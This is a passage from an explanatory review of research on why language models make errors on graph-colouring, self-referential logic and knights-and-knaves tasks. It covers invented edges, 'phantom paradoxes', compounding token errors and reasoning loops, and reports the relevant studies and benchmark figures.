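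Error rates were slightly higher with 20 edges than with 19 at every level of the greedy score. This fits the invented-edge explanation, because a single false edge is more likely to make a graph impossible when the graph already has many edges.

The control covers two models and only eight-node graphs, which need little searching. Models can probably do most of that search within a long chain of thought. On larger graphs, search and bookkeeping matter more, and Zhang and colleagues found more errors in execution than in recalling the graph in GrAlgoBench. In the 12-node test, invented edges still accounted for most false "impossible" answers in three of the four combinations of model and wording. In the fourth, Grok 3 Mini with the mathematical wording, they accounted for 9 of 24.

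### Does the model confuse the prompt with its own text?

The prompt contains all the true edges, and the prompts and responses were short enough for the models to have the whole text available throughout. Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that reasoning models may not distinguish properly between information in the prompt, which is reliable, and statements in their own chain of thought, which may not be. They propose marking each token as part of the prompt or the chain of thought, much as transformers already mark each token's position.

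None of their experiments tests this hypothesis. It could explain why a false edge persists, because once the model has written the edge down, later steps build on it, as they do on other early errors. It does not explain where the edge comes from, since the first false mention has no earlier one to copy. It also does not predict that false edges will cluster around the last nodes.

Earlier work on GPT-4, which answers without a long chain of thought, also gives a reason for doubt. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check graph colourings instead of finding them. A program can do this easily by comparing the two colours at the ends of each edge. They gave the model 500 proposed colourings of 100 small graphs, and it rejected 113 of the 118 that were correct.

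GPT-4 typically justified a rejection by claiming that an edge joined two nodes of the same colour. In 100 colourings constructed to be correct, the researchers counted 72 cases with invented edges and 29 with a misstated node colour. The categories in their table do not add up to 100, so these figures are approximate. Invented edges were rarer in random colourings, with 26 cases in 100. Random colourings contain many real conflicts, so a model that picks any pair of same-coloured nodes is more likely to find one.

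The prompt probably encouraged this. It instructed GPT-4 to reply with a fixed sentence if the colouring was correct and to point out the conflict if it was not. Once GPT-4 starts to describe a conflict, it has to name a pair of nodes, and two nodes of the same colour are the obvious candidates. Here the false edge may result from the wrong verdict, whereas in the adversarial colouring test it seems to cause the wrong verdict.

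GPT-4 invented edges in replies of a sentence or two, where it had hardly any text of its own to confuse with the prompt. When Stechly and colleagues asked it to reason step by step first, it wrote more but wrongly rejected fewer of the 118 correct colourings, 71 instead of 113. It also accepted more of the 382 faulty ones, 41 instead of 25. Confusing the prompt with the chain of thought may still add to the problem in reasoning models, but models can invent edges without it.

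GPT-4 coloured 16% of the graphs correctly at the first attempt. When it checked its own answers and revised them for up to 15 rounds, accuracy fell to 2%, because the false conflicts led it to replace correct colourings with wrong ones. When an ordinary program checked the answers instead and told GPT-4 only whether each was right, accuracy reached 38%. Generating 15 separate answers and having the program pick out a correct one did about as well, at 40%.

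### Listing edges and using them

A model may also be able to report the edges correctly and still get them wrong while solving the problem. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, found this in tests of eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude. They adapted experiments on how people learn the layout of an environment, turning the layouts into written descriptions of connected rooms, social ties or objects.

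When asked which rooms or items were connected, models generally listed the connections well. When asked for a route through a graph with several dense clusters, the same models invented connections, took detours or went in loops. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained invented steps. When asked for the shortest path to a node one cluster away, GPT-4 failed all 30 attempts at the most predictable sampling setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the others.

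Models did worse on a 7-node tree than on a 12-node graph of parallel lines, so size alone did not determine the results. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that models cope when the prompt spells out whole routes but struggle when they have to piece routes together from single connections. An edge list gives only single connections. GPT-5-mini's spanning-tree results from 2026 show a similar gap between transcribing a graph and working with it.

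Dai and colleagues propose that models learn during training to compress a familiar two-step route into a direct link. This could explain some of these invented steps, but not the bias towards (6,7). In the dense graphs of the colouring experiments, a two-step route connects almost every pair of nodes, so compression should produce false edges all over the graph.

### What attention does with a graph written as text

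All the evidence so far comes from what models write, but Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, measured activity inside a model. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, 5,000 questions about films. Each question came with a list of up to 20 facts that included the answer, written in the form "Conspiracy release_year 2001". This fact is a labeled edge that joins a film to a year.

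The first of their two measures concerns attention. For each question, the researchers marked the facts on the shortest path from the question's subject to the correct answer as core facts. They then subtracted the attention on the rest of the input from the attention on the core facts, and averaged the difference over all layers and all answer tokens. The result lies between −1 and 1. Its median was 0.727, which means about 86% of the measured attention went to the core facts.

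The second measure concerns the small network that follows attention in each layer. The measure compares the model's internal representation of each token in the answer with those of the core facts and their neighbours, and records the closest match. A low value suggests that the answer has drifted from the supplied facts, perhaps towards something the model memorised in training.

Wrong answers had slightly more attention on the core facts and a weaker match with the supplied facts. Both differences are statistically significant, but with 5,000 questions even tiny differences are. The two measures' correlations with correctness are only 0.05 and 0.15 in size, so each alone accounts for at most about 2% of the variation. The next table splits the answers at the median of each measure and gives the percentage that were wrong, along with results for two-step questions and questions about tables.

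| Attention on core facts | Match with supplied facts | One-step questions | Two-step questions | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

Errors are least frequent in every column when attention is broad and the match is close. When the match is weak, concentrated attention goes with fewer errors than broad attention on one-step questions, but about three times as many on two-step questions. On tables, Llama-2-7B fails so often that its error rate differs little with either measure.

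Li and colleagues describe concentrated attention as reliance on a shortcut. That description is odd for one-step questions, because the core fact states the answer and a careful reader would concentrate on it too. They also define hallucination broadly, counting any answer whose words do not match the correct one closely enough, whether or not the model invented a fact.

A classifier trained on both measures rated a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one 83% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 85% for Qwen2.5-7B, where guessing would give 50%. With either measure alone, the figure was between 51% and 63%. This is good evidence that a model's internal state contains signs of a coming error, but it does not establish what causes the error, because the researchers did not change anything inside the models to see whether the answers changed.

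The study's tasks also differ from colouring problems in which models invent edges. A model may wrongly recall a film's release year that appeared in its training data, but it has no memory of whether an edge joins nodes 6 and 7 in a random graph. The largest models in the study had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none was solving a problem that required search.

### Evidence from 2026 models

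No one seems to have published a repeat of the edge counts on 2026 models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring, and used a program to check every answer. Accuracy fell sharply, often by more than 50%, once difficulty passed a threshold that depended on the task. The failures they describe include broken constraints, contradictory intermediate states and reasoning that stops too early, but none of these categories separates a misread graph from a bad search.

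*GTBench* (2026) tests GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on graph theory exercises, such as a proof about regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of edges. A general proof like this doesn't include an edge list, so the models can't misread one.

*GraphWalk* (2026), which is not the same as OpenAI's GraphWalks test, lets models explore a graph by calling tools. Without the tools, models often started from a wrong or hallucinated node, which led the rest of their reasoning astray. They also tended to stop after looking at a node's first few connections, even when the answer was further down the same list. This is a form of forgetting edges, the error that Heyman and Zylberberg could not count.

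In the 2025 results, more reasoning sharply reduced errors in both models that offered a choice of effort, and at high effort they were almost perfect on 8-node graphs. At 12 nodes, the same two models were wrong up to a few per cent of the time, and Grok 3 Mini invented edges considerably more often than at 8. The strongest current models would probably make few such errors on graphs of either size, so a useful repeat of the study would need larger ones. The original problems, prompts and code are public.

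## Circular statements that models wrongly call contradictions

In the colouring experiments, most of the models' wrong answers were claims that a solvable problem was impossible. Models make a similar mistake with statements that refer to each other, reporting a contradiction even though some choice of truth values is consistent with all of them.

### Circles with no solution, several or one

Let x be a list that gives each statement in a set a truth value, 1 for true or 0 for false. Each statement makes a claim about the values of others, so x determines which claims hold, and F(x) is the list of results. An assignment is consistent if x = F(x), which means that the statements x marks true hold and those it marks false do not. Such a list is a fixed point of F, and some newer models search for fixed points by design.

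For the liar sentence, F(x) = 1 − x, and neither 0 nor 1 solves the equation. For "This sentence is true", which logicians call the truth-teller, F(x) = x, so both values work and nothing decides between them. A circle can also have exactly one solution, as in an example from Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

Propagation can't settle the value of any of these three statements. It starts by marking all three "unknown" and then works in rounds, filling in any value that the known ones determine. An "and" is false as soon as one part is false, and an "or" is true as soon as one part is true, even if the rest is unknown. But A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A or B, so the first round changes nothing, and no later round can either.

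Checking all eight assignments gives the answer. Each row of the table shows the assumed values on the left and the resulting values of the three claims on the right.

| Assumed A, B, C | Resulting A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **1, 1, 0** | **1, 1, 0** |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

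Only one row reproduces itself, so A and B are true and C is false. Feeding each result back in as the next guess does not find this row, because any other starting guess ends in a loop from 0, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 1 to 1, 0, 0 and back, rather like a chain of thought that starts repeating itself.

The solver only needs to check two cases. If A is true, then B is true and C is false, which is consistent because C's claim is false. If A is false, then B is false and C is true, but C claims that B is true. This is a contradiction, so A must be true.

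### Groundedness, and why circles require search

The philosopher Saul Kripke called a sentence grounded if evaluation that starts from "unknown" eventually gives it a value. This happens when the chain of references ends at something that does not depend on further claims about truth. A sentence that mentions itself can still be grounded. For example, "Either 2 + 2 = 4 or this sentence is false" is true because its first half is true. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", is ungrounded but not paradoxical. "This sentence is either true or false" is also ungrounded, although true is the only value that fits it.

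If a set of n statements contains no circle, propagation finds every truth value within n rounds. If every statement depends on the others and none contains a fixed fact, propagation finds none of them, whether the set has no solution, one or several. The solver then has to solve x = F(x) for all the statements at once, and the number of possible assignments doubles with each added statement, from 8 for three statements to 256 for eight.

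Checking whether circular statements are consistent is a form of the Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether any choice of truth values makes a formula true. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes this connection for knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. Satisfiability is NP-complete, like the six harder tasks in GraphArena, but small cases are usually manageable. As *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) notes, a solver can assume the first character is truthful and rule out many possibilities early.

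### The phantom paradox experiment

To test how models handle circular statements that have a solution, Bae generated 144 circular systems of four, five or six statements. A solution is a consistent assignment of truth values to all the statements. For each system, the model must label one statement TRUE or FALSE if it has that value in every solution, UNDERDETERMINED if both values are possible, or INCONSISTENT if the system has no solution. The main analysis uses the 56 systems with exactly one solution, so INCONSISTENT is always wrong. Bae calls this error a phantom paradox.

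Each circular system has three comparison versions. The cycle-free version puts the statements in a random order and replaces every reference a statement makes to itself or a later statement with the referenced statement's value in the solution. In the example, the order A, B, C turns A and B into plain assertions of TRUE and leaves C unchanged. Propagation then settles A and B in the first round and C in the second, with the same answers as before.

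The constraint version keeps the logic but never mentions truth. For example, B's claim becomes two conditions on the variables B and C, that at least one holds and at least one does not. The likelihood-matched version is a cycle-free prompt, sometimes with renamed statements, to which the model assigns about the same average probability per token as to the circular one. It controls for the possibility that models just do worse on unusual text.

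The four open models were Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.2-11B and Llama-3.3-70B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, and answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long. The next table gives the percentage of INCONSISTENT answers and of correct answers for the 56 systems.

| Model | Circular: INCONSISTENT | Cycle-free: INCONSISTENT | Constraints: INCONSISTENT | Circular: correct | Cycle-free: correct | Constraints: correct |
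|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 71 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55 | 44 | 23 | 16 | 38 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 83 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 1 | 5 | 64 | 98 | 30 |
| Average | 45 | 14 | 9 | 32 | 72 | 18 |

On average, the models reported a contradiction 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular systems than for the cycle-free versions (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2). The gap is large in two models and about 12 points in the other two. The gap for Llama-3.2-11B is not statistically significant, because that model also called 44% of the cycle-free versions contradictory.

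Half the circular and cycle-free prompts used registers that could be on or off instead of statements that could be true or false. The gap between circular and cycle-free prompts was 32 points with registers and 30 with statements, so the word "true" does not cause it.

The likelihood-matched comparison gave a gap of 37.1 points, but it largely repeats the first comparison, because the closest match was the ordinary cycle-free version in 159 of the 171 cases where a match existed. All four models assigned a higher probability per token to the circular prompts than to the cycle-free ones, which is simpler evidence against the odd-text explanation.

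Individual verdicts were unstable. The main runs processed prompts in batches, which slightly changes a model's arithmetic. When Bae reran 256 of the prompts one at a time, only 175 got the same label. The gap was 30.5 points in the rerun and 27.3 points for the same prompts in batches, so the average is much more reliable than any single answer.

### Form or difficulty?

Removing the cycles also makes a problem much easier, so the gap in the cycle-free comparison could come from models answering INCONSISTENT whenever they get stuck. The constraint version can test this explanation because it still requires search. The models did even worse on it, with 18% correct, yet they reported a contradiction only 9% of the time. Their most common wrong answer was UNDERDETERMINED. Bae infers that models take it as a sign of contradiction when truth values depend on one another and never settle, and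 that difficulty does not trigger the verdict.

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) reports that on ordinary logic problems, models tend to answer that a formula has a solution, even in sets of formulas where almost none do. Wrongly calling circular statements contradictions is the opposite error, so it needs its own explanation.

Rewriting the problem as constraints made the models less likely to report any contradiction, true or false, so the low rate for constraints does not mean that the models judged them better. For the 36 systems that have no solution, correct INCONSISTENT answers fell from 64% in the circular form to 16% in the constraint form. In the circular form, the models also reported a contradiction for 43% of the solvable systems, so their answers gave some information about whether a system had a solution, but not much. These results still fit the inference that the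 form of the question sets the model's default answer.

Some phantom paradoxes may come from an unfinished search. In the example, a solver who supposes that A is false soon reaches a contradiction, and might stop there without trying the case where A is true. Bae compared the models' final labels and internal states but not their written steps, so it is unknown how often this happened. Unfinished searches cannot explain every phantom paradox, because they should have produced many false contradictions in the constraint version too.

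In 15 of the 56 systems, unlike in the A, B, C example, feeding each result back in as the next guess reaches the solution from any starting guess. Propagation from "unknown" still settles nothing in these systems. When Bae compared them with the other 41, Gemma reported a contradiction in 57% of its answers on the 15 systems, 63% on the other 41 and 4% on the cycle-free versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen showed a similar pattern. The models' verdicts seem to depend on whether propagation works, but Bae did not plan this comparison in advance and 15 systems is a small sample.

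Circularity and ungroundedness always occur together in the 144 systems, so the main experiment cannot separate their effects. A smaller set of 64 natural-language items is meant to do so, using pairs of self-referential sentences that have the same correct value but differ in whether they are grounded. Models answered INCONSISTENT 23.4 points more often for the ungrounded sentences. The difference was 37.5 points when the correct value was false and 9.4 when it was true. An ungrounded sentence whose only possible value is false can contain a contradiction, as "This sentence is both true and false" does, so models may have reacted to the contradiction instead of the ungroundedness. The evidence that groundedness matters, rather than circularity itself, is therefore weaker than the evidence for the main result.

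### What the models' internal states show

In many models, a direction in the space of a layer's internal states separates true statements from false ones. To find it, Bae recorded the states for 64 true sums and 64 false ones, such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", and took the difference between the two averages. Projecting the state at the end of a question onto this direction shows whether the model leans towards true or false before it starts reasoning.

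One of four predictions about these measurements held, that the lean towards the correct answer would be stronger for cycle-free versions than for circular systems. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations. When the researcher used this lean to rank random pairs of questions, one with the answer TRUE and one with the answer FALSE, the ranking was correct 69% to 85% of the time for cycle-free versions, depending on the model, and 44% to 51% of the time for circular systems, which is no better than chance.

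The other three predictions failed. Bae expected the later layers to keep revising their state more on circular systems, but the difference was close to zero. Bae also predicted that attention would spread more widely, but it was slightly narrower. The constraint version was expected to behave like the cycle-free one, but it showed hardly any lean towards the correct answer either.

The truth signal was also missing in the constraint version, yet the models seldom called that version contradictory, so a missing truth signal cannot be enough to produce a phantom paradox. Splitting the 56 cycle-free versions by how many rounds propagation needs to settle the statement in question supports the same conclusion. The truth signal was 0.61 standard deviations stronger than in the circular system in the 27 versions that need one round, but only 0.03 stronger in the 29 that need two to four. The gap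 in false contradictions was 31.0 points in both groups.

The models may work out values that need several steps only after the measurement, while writing their reasoning. Bae also did not alter internal states to see whether the answers changed, so these results are correlations. A classifier trained to recognise circular systems from the internal states of three models did well on the fourth when it was Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen but failed when it was Gemma or Llama-3.2-11B, so the classifier would not work as a general warning signal.

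### How far the result reaches

The study has one author and covers four open models, one prompt format and short answers. The models are modest by the standards of late 2026. Qwen, the most accurate, reported phantom paradoxes in only 13% of its answers to circular systems. It also used far more of its token allowance than the others and gave no usable final answer to 16% of the circular prompts, mostly because it ran out of tokens. Longer reasoning may well reduce the error, but a comparison of four models that differ in many ways is not enough to show this.

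Bae concludes that a fair benchmark of paradoxes needs unsolvable circles, solvable circles, and versions with the cycles removed, regardless of the size of the effect in any one model. If a benchmark contains only unsolvable circles, a model can score well by answering "paradox" whenever statements about truth refer to each other. For practical use, Bae suggests translating such statements into constraints and passing them to an external solver, because the models solve the constraint version badly. Similarly, models do better on large graphs when they write a program.

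### Knights and knaves

Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, so a character is a knight exactly when that character's claim is true. A puzzle about them is therefore an equation of the form x = F(x). Every claim refers to some character, so these puzzles are circular in Bae's sense. Puzzle makers choose puzzles with a single solution, which the solver has to find.

Xie, Huang and colleagues generated puzzles with two to eight characters and tested 17 models, counting an answer as correct only if it identified every character. Apart from o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the best score was 70% with two characters and 11% with eight. Random guessing would score 25% and 0.4%. The o1 model solved 86% of the puzzles with eight characters and 67% of those with eighteen, where there are 262,144 possible assignments.

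They mainly wanted to know whether models memorise such puzzles or learn to solve them. They measured memorisation by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of its solved puzzles that it gets wrong after a small change. For example, if a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 45 of those 90 after the researchers replace one claim with another, its memorisation score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. GPT-4o-mini solved almost all of its smaller training puzzles. On training puzzles with eight characters, memorisation scores reached about 0.5. Changing a claim lowered the models' accuracy more than changing names or wording. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that knights lied, accuracy fell almost to zero, perhaps because the models still treated knights as truth-tellers.

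The same training also improved the models on new puzzles, including ones with a different number of characters, even when the training examples contained only answers and no reasoning. Accuracy on unseen puzzles rose as memorisation increased. The two models had partly learned a method and partly memorised examples, and a high score on familiar puzzles would not show how much they had done of each.

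Reinforcement learning produced larger gains. In *Logic-RL*, a separate group (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. The model received a reward for a correct final answer in the required format and had no example solutions to copy. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved for each number of characters.

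| Model | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 99 | 97 | 94 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 77 | 75 | 83 |
| o1 | 83 | 38 | 35 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 49 | 23 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49 | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99 | 94 | 91 | 67 |

After training, the small model solved two thirds of the puzzles with eight characters, a size it had never practised on. Its answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives. The improvement came from training and longer reasoning. The model still wrote one token at a time through the same number of layers, so neither constraint had prevented it from solving circular puzzles of this size.

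The o1 score of 20% with eight characters is hard to reconcile with the 86% in the memorisation study. Different prompts, model versions, puzzle settings or answer formats could all contribute to the gap, so scores on these puzzles are best compared within a single study.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), a cheap benchmark designed to run every day, includes about a dozen knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to six characters. In one of them, A calls B a liar, B calls C a liar, and C calls both A and B truth-tellers. Since A calls B a liar, A and B cannot both be truthful, so C is lying. B is therefore a knight, because B correctly calls C a liar, and A is a knave.

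In the second half of August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 92% on these puzzles, Claude Opus 5 91%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 88%, GPT-5.5 79%, Claude Fable 5 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 74%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero. The models had no tools and at most five minutes per puzzle.

These numbers probably understate what the models can do. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the expected text, so a correct solution counted as wrong if the model added a sentence of explanation, as Anthropic's models often did. Guessing would sometimes solve these puzzles, so a score of zero looks more like a formatting failure than a logic failure. There are also so few puzzles that a model loses eight to ten points if it misses the same one every day.

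None of these scores measures how often a model wrongly calls consistent circular statements contradictory. The puzzles ask who is a knight and who is a knave, and "contradiction" is not one of the possible answers. A model could solve nearly all of them and still make this mistake when a question offers that answer.

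## Errors that accumulate and loops during generation

Of the four candidate causes, generation has the simplest and best-known argument, that small chances of error add up over a long answer. Yann LeCun, who popularised the argument while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, expressed it as a formula.

### LeCun's formula

Suppose every token has the same probability e of being wrong. An answer of n tokens is then entirely right with probability

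P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is 1% per token, a 200-token answer has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of being right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the rule of thumb that the chance of being right halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1%, and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%.

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) used the formula to argue that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Eighteen months later, LeCun (2025) showed a slide with the added note that the formula assumes independent errors. He had already called this "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

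Yann LeCun has not changed his conclusion. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he regards the language-model approach as essentially a dead end, and that his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to pursue a different one. The Harvard slides also list mathematics among the things autoregressive models are not good at, but AI proofs in 2026 have made that claim out of date.

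The formula does reflect a weakness of teacher forcing, which gives the model no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured its effect in older models and found that total errors grew with the square of the text's length. Each new token was therefore riskier than the last, which is worse than the constant error rate in LeCun's formula.

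### What the formula assumes

LeCun defines e as the probability that a token takes the answer out of the set of correct answers. A model can make a mistake without leaving that set. For example, it may write that an edge joins nodes 6 and 7, check the edge list, withdraw the claim and still answer correctly. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this explicit by counting a text as having drifted only when the model has committed to a meaning from which it cannot recover the target. Under this definition, e may be far smaller than the rate at which a model makes mistakes.

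Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. The table starts from an error rate of 1% per token and shows how the chance of success changes under different assumptions about errors.

| Behaviour of errors | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and permanent | 13% | below 0.001% |
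| The model repairs nine in ten at once | 82% | 14% |
| Wrong tokens come in runs of 20 | 90% | 37% |
| After an error, each new token has a 9% chance of putting the text right | 90% | 90% |

Repairing nine errors in ten lowers the failure rate for a 200-token answer from 87% to 18%. At 2,000 tokens the rate is back at 86%, because repairing a fixed share of errors lowers e but the failure rate still rises with length in the same way. Only in the last row, where the model can recover from an error at any later point, does length stop mattering. The chance that the text is on track then settles at 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90%, however long the text gets. This row measures whether the text is right at the end, even if some earlier tokens were wrong, and that is the relevant measure for a final answer that follows a long chain of thought.

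The last row is an example of the alternative that Miranda proposes to test against LeCun's formula. The test would compare how well each fits the success rates of real systems at different lengths. These systems would include a strict checker, such as Lean, that lets the model go back and try again.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token is equally risky. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that these key tokens carry most of the risk. Their formula has two error rates, where k is the number of key tokens:

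P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In the five-node example graph, the E chosen after A is a key token, but the D that follows is not, because E leads only to D.

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens does not by itself make a perfect answer more likely. A 200-token answer with a 1% error rate contains two errors on average. If both fall among 18 key tokens, each key token is wrong 11% of the time, and the chance of a perfect answer is 12%, slightly lower than if the errors were spread evenly. As answers get longer, this chance falls more slowly only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it does, but they also describe the share of key tokens as small and stable, which would keep the decay exponential. They call their work a synthesis and have not measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

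This assumption looks doubtful for large graphs solved by hand. A spanning tree of 140 nodes needs 139 edges, and whether an edge is safe to add depends on the edges already chosen, so the number of steps that matter grows with the graph.

### The chain-rule reply

Defenders of next-token prediction reply that, by the chain rule of probability, every distribution of answers has a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly. That predictor gives each possible next token the probability it has in the distribution, given the answer so far.

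For the example graph, the ideal distribution puts all its probability on A→E→D. The matching predictor gives E a probability of 1 after A, and D a probability of 1 after E. Its error rate e is zero, so the probability of getting every token right, (1 − e)ⁿ, is 1 at any length n. Errors are therefore not an inherent result of writing one token at a time.

The reply and LeCun's formula are compatible, because the reply describes what some predictor could do, while the formula describes a predictor that makes errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that neither addresses whether training produces an accurate predictor.

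Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, connect the two positions mathematically. If the kind of network being trained can represent the correct distribution, next-token prediction gets closer to it as the number of examples grows, and the guarantee does not weaken as answers get longer. If the network cannot represent it, next-token prediction may produce a version whose errors grow in proportion to answer length, even when a much better version exists.

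Changing how training scores individual tokens does not remove this growth, because Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up token-by-token scores has the same limit. Other methods can avoid the limit in theory, but the researchers also show that no efficient algorithm can remove most of the growth, even for a simple class of models, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

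*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) likewise suggests that the error accumulation seen in practice comes from the network's design, the data or the training process, not from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. For graph problems, it therefore matters what a network with a fixed number of layers can represent. If finding the right next node takes more computation than one pass through the layers allows, errors can accumulate when the model answers directly.

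### Snowballing in the models of 2023

A single early token can also cause most of the later errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three topics: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The flight questions are graph connectivity problems. Each lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the correct answer is always no.

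GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No" and gave the explanation afterwards. On the flight questions, GPT-3.5 was wrong 82% of the time, GPT-4 88% and Llama 97%. The models typically justified a wrong "yes" with a route that included a flight not on the list.

In one reply GPT-4 gave the route F→H→K→G→B→I, although the list contains no flight from K to G. When asked about that flight in a new session, GPT-4 correctly replied that it did not exist. Averaged over the three topics, GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its own false claims in this way, GPT-4 87% and Llama 94%. On the flight questions alone, all three recognised at least 94%.

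These recognition rates may overstate the models' ability to recognise false claims. Every claim that the researchers put back to them was false, so a model that tended to answer no would score well without checking anything. A tendency to answer yes would also explain some of the errors on the original flight questions. Even so, the models could usually reject the false flight when they had no earlier wrong answer to justify, which is consistent with GPT-4 inventing edges to justify rejecting correct colourings.

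More randomness in sampling did not help. GPT-4 got 442 of the 500 flight questions wrong with no randomness and 437 wrong with a lot. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the error rate on flights to about 30% for both GPT models, because they then worked through part of the problem before answering. But when each question asked about three pairs of cities instead of one, the models again got more than half wrong.

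The study suggests that the models persist in their errors because published text rarely includes discarded drafts, so a model trained on it learns to treat what it has already written as correct. The researchers proposed training models on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by a retraction.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models often backtrack and check their work in their chain of thought. A 2023 forum discussion, *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, had already raised the main arguments about whether this could help. One commenter argued that written-out reasoning refutes LeCun, since a model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer. The chance of error can then fall as the text gets longer.

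Another participant replied that generated text moves further from anything in the training data as it gets longer, and that a model can be expected to correct only the kinds of mistakes it has seen corrected. On this view, grammar should stay correct indefinitely, because people make and fix grammatical mistakes in public, while scientific papers should be much harder. Chains of thought full of false starts supply some of the missing examples of correction.

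*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested both sides of this argument by giving models the plan and the facts for a long task, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Models made more mistakes when the text contained their earlier mistakes. Errors are therefore not independent, and here the dependence makes results worse than the formula predicts. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting a model think before answering reduced the effect and allowed it to complete much longer tasks.

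Claude Opus 5 earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the rate of unrecoverable errors must now be very small on some problems. At a constant rate of one unrecoverable error per 10,000 tokens, a 50,000-token proof would have less than a 1% chance of success.

Most of the models' own checks in GrAlgoBench found no error, but a system outside the model can also correct its errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million steps by sampling several answers for each step and taking a vote. Under LeCun's formula, a model working alone would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million steps to have an even chance of finishing.

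Voting makes this feasible because it multiplies small probabilities. Suppose a model gets one step in a thousand wrong, its samples are independent, and the first answer to get three votes wins. A wrong answer then wins about once in 100 million steps.

That calculation fails if the samples make the same mistake. In the colouring experiments, models kept inventing an edge between the last two nodes, and a vote among attempts with the same bias could confirm the false edge. Voting works best for slips in a known procedure and helps less when the model consistently misreads the graph.

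### Why reasoning models repeat themselves

Backtracking lets a model recover from a mistake, but it also lets the model go back and repeat the same step. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied open reasoning models that get stuck repeating the same text. They counted a response as a loop if any run of 30 consecutive words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. They tested the models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students.

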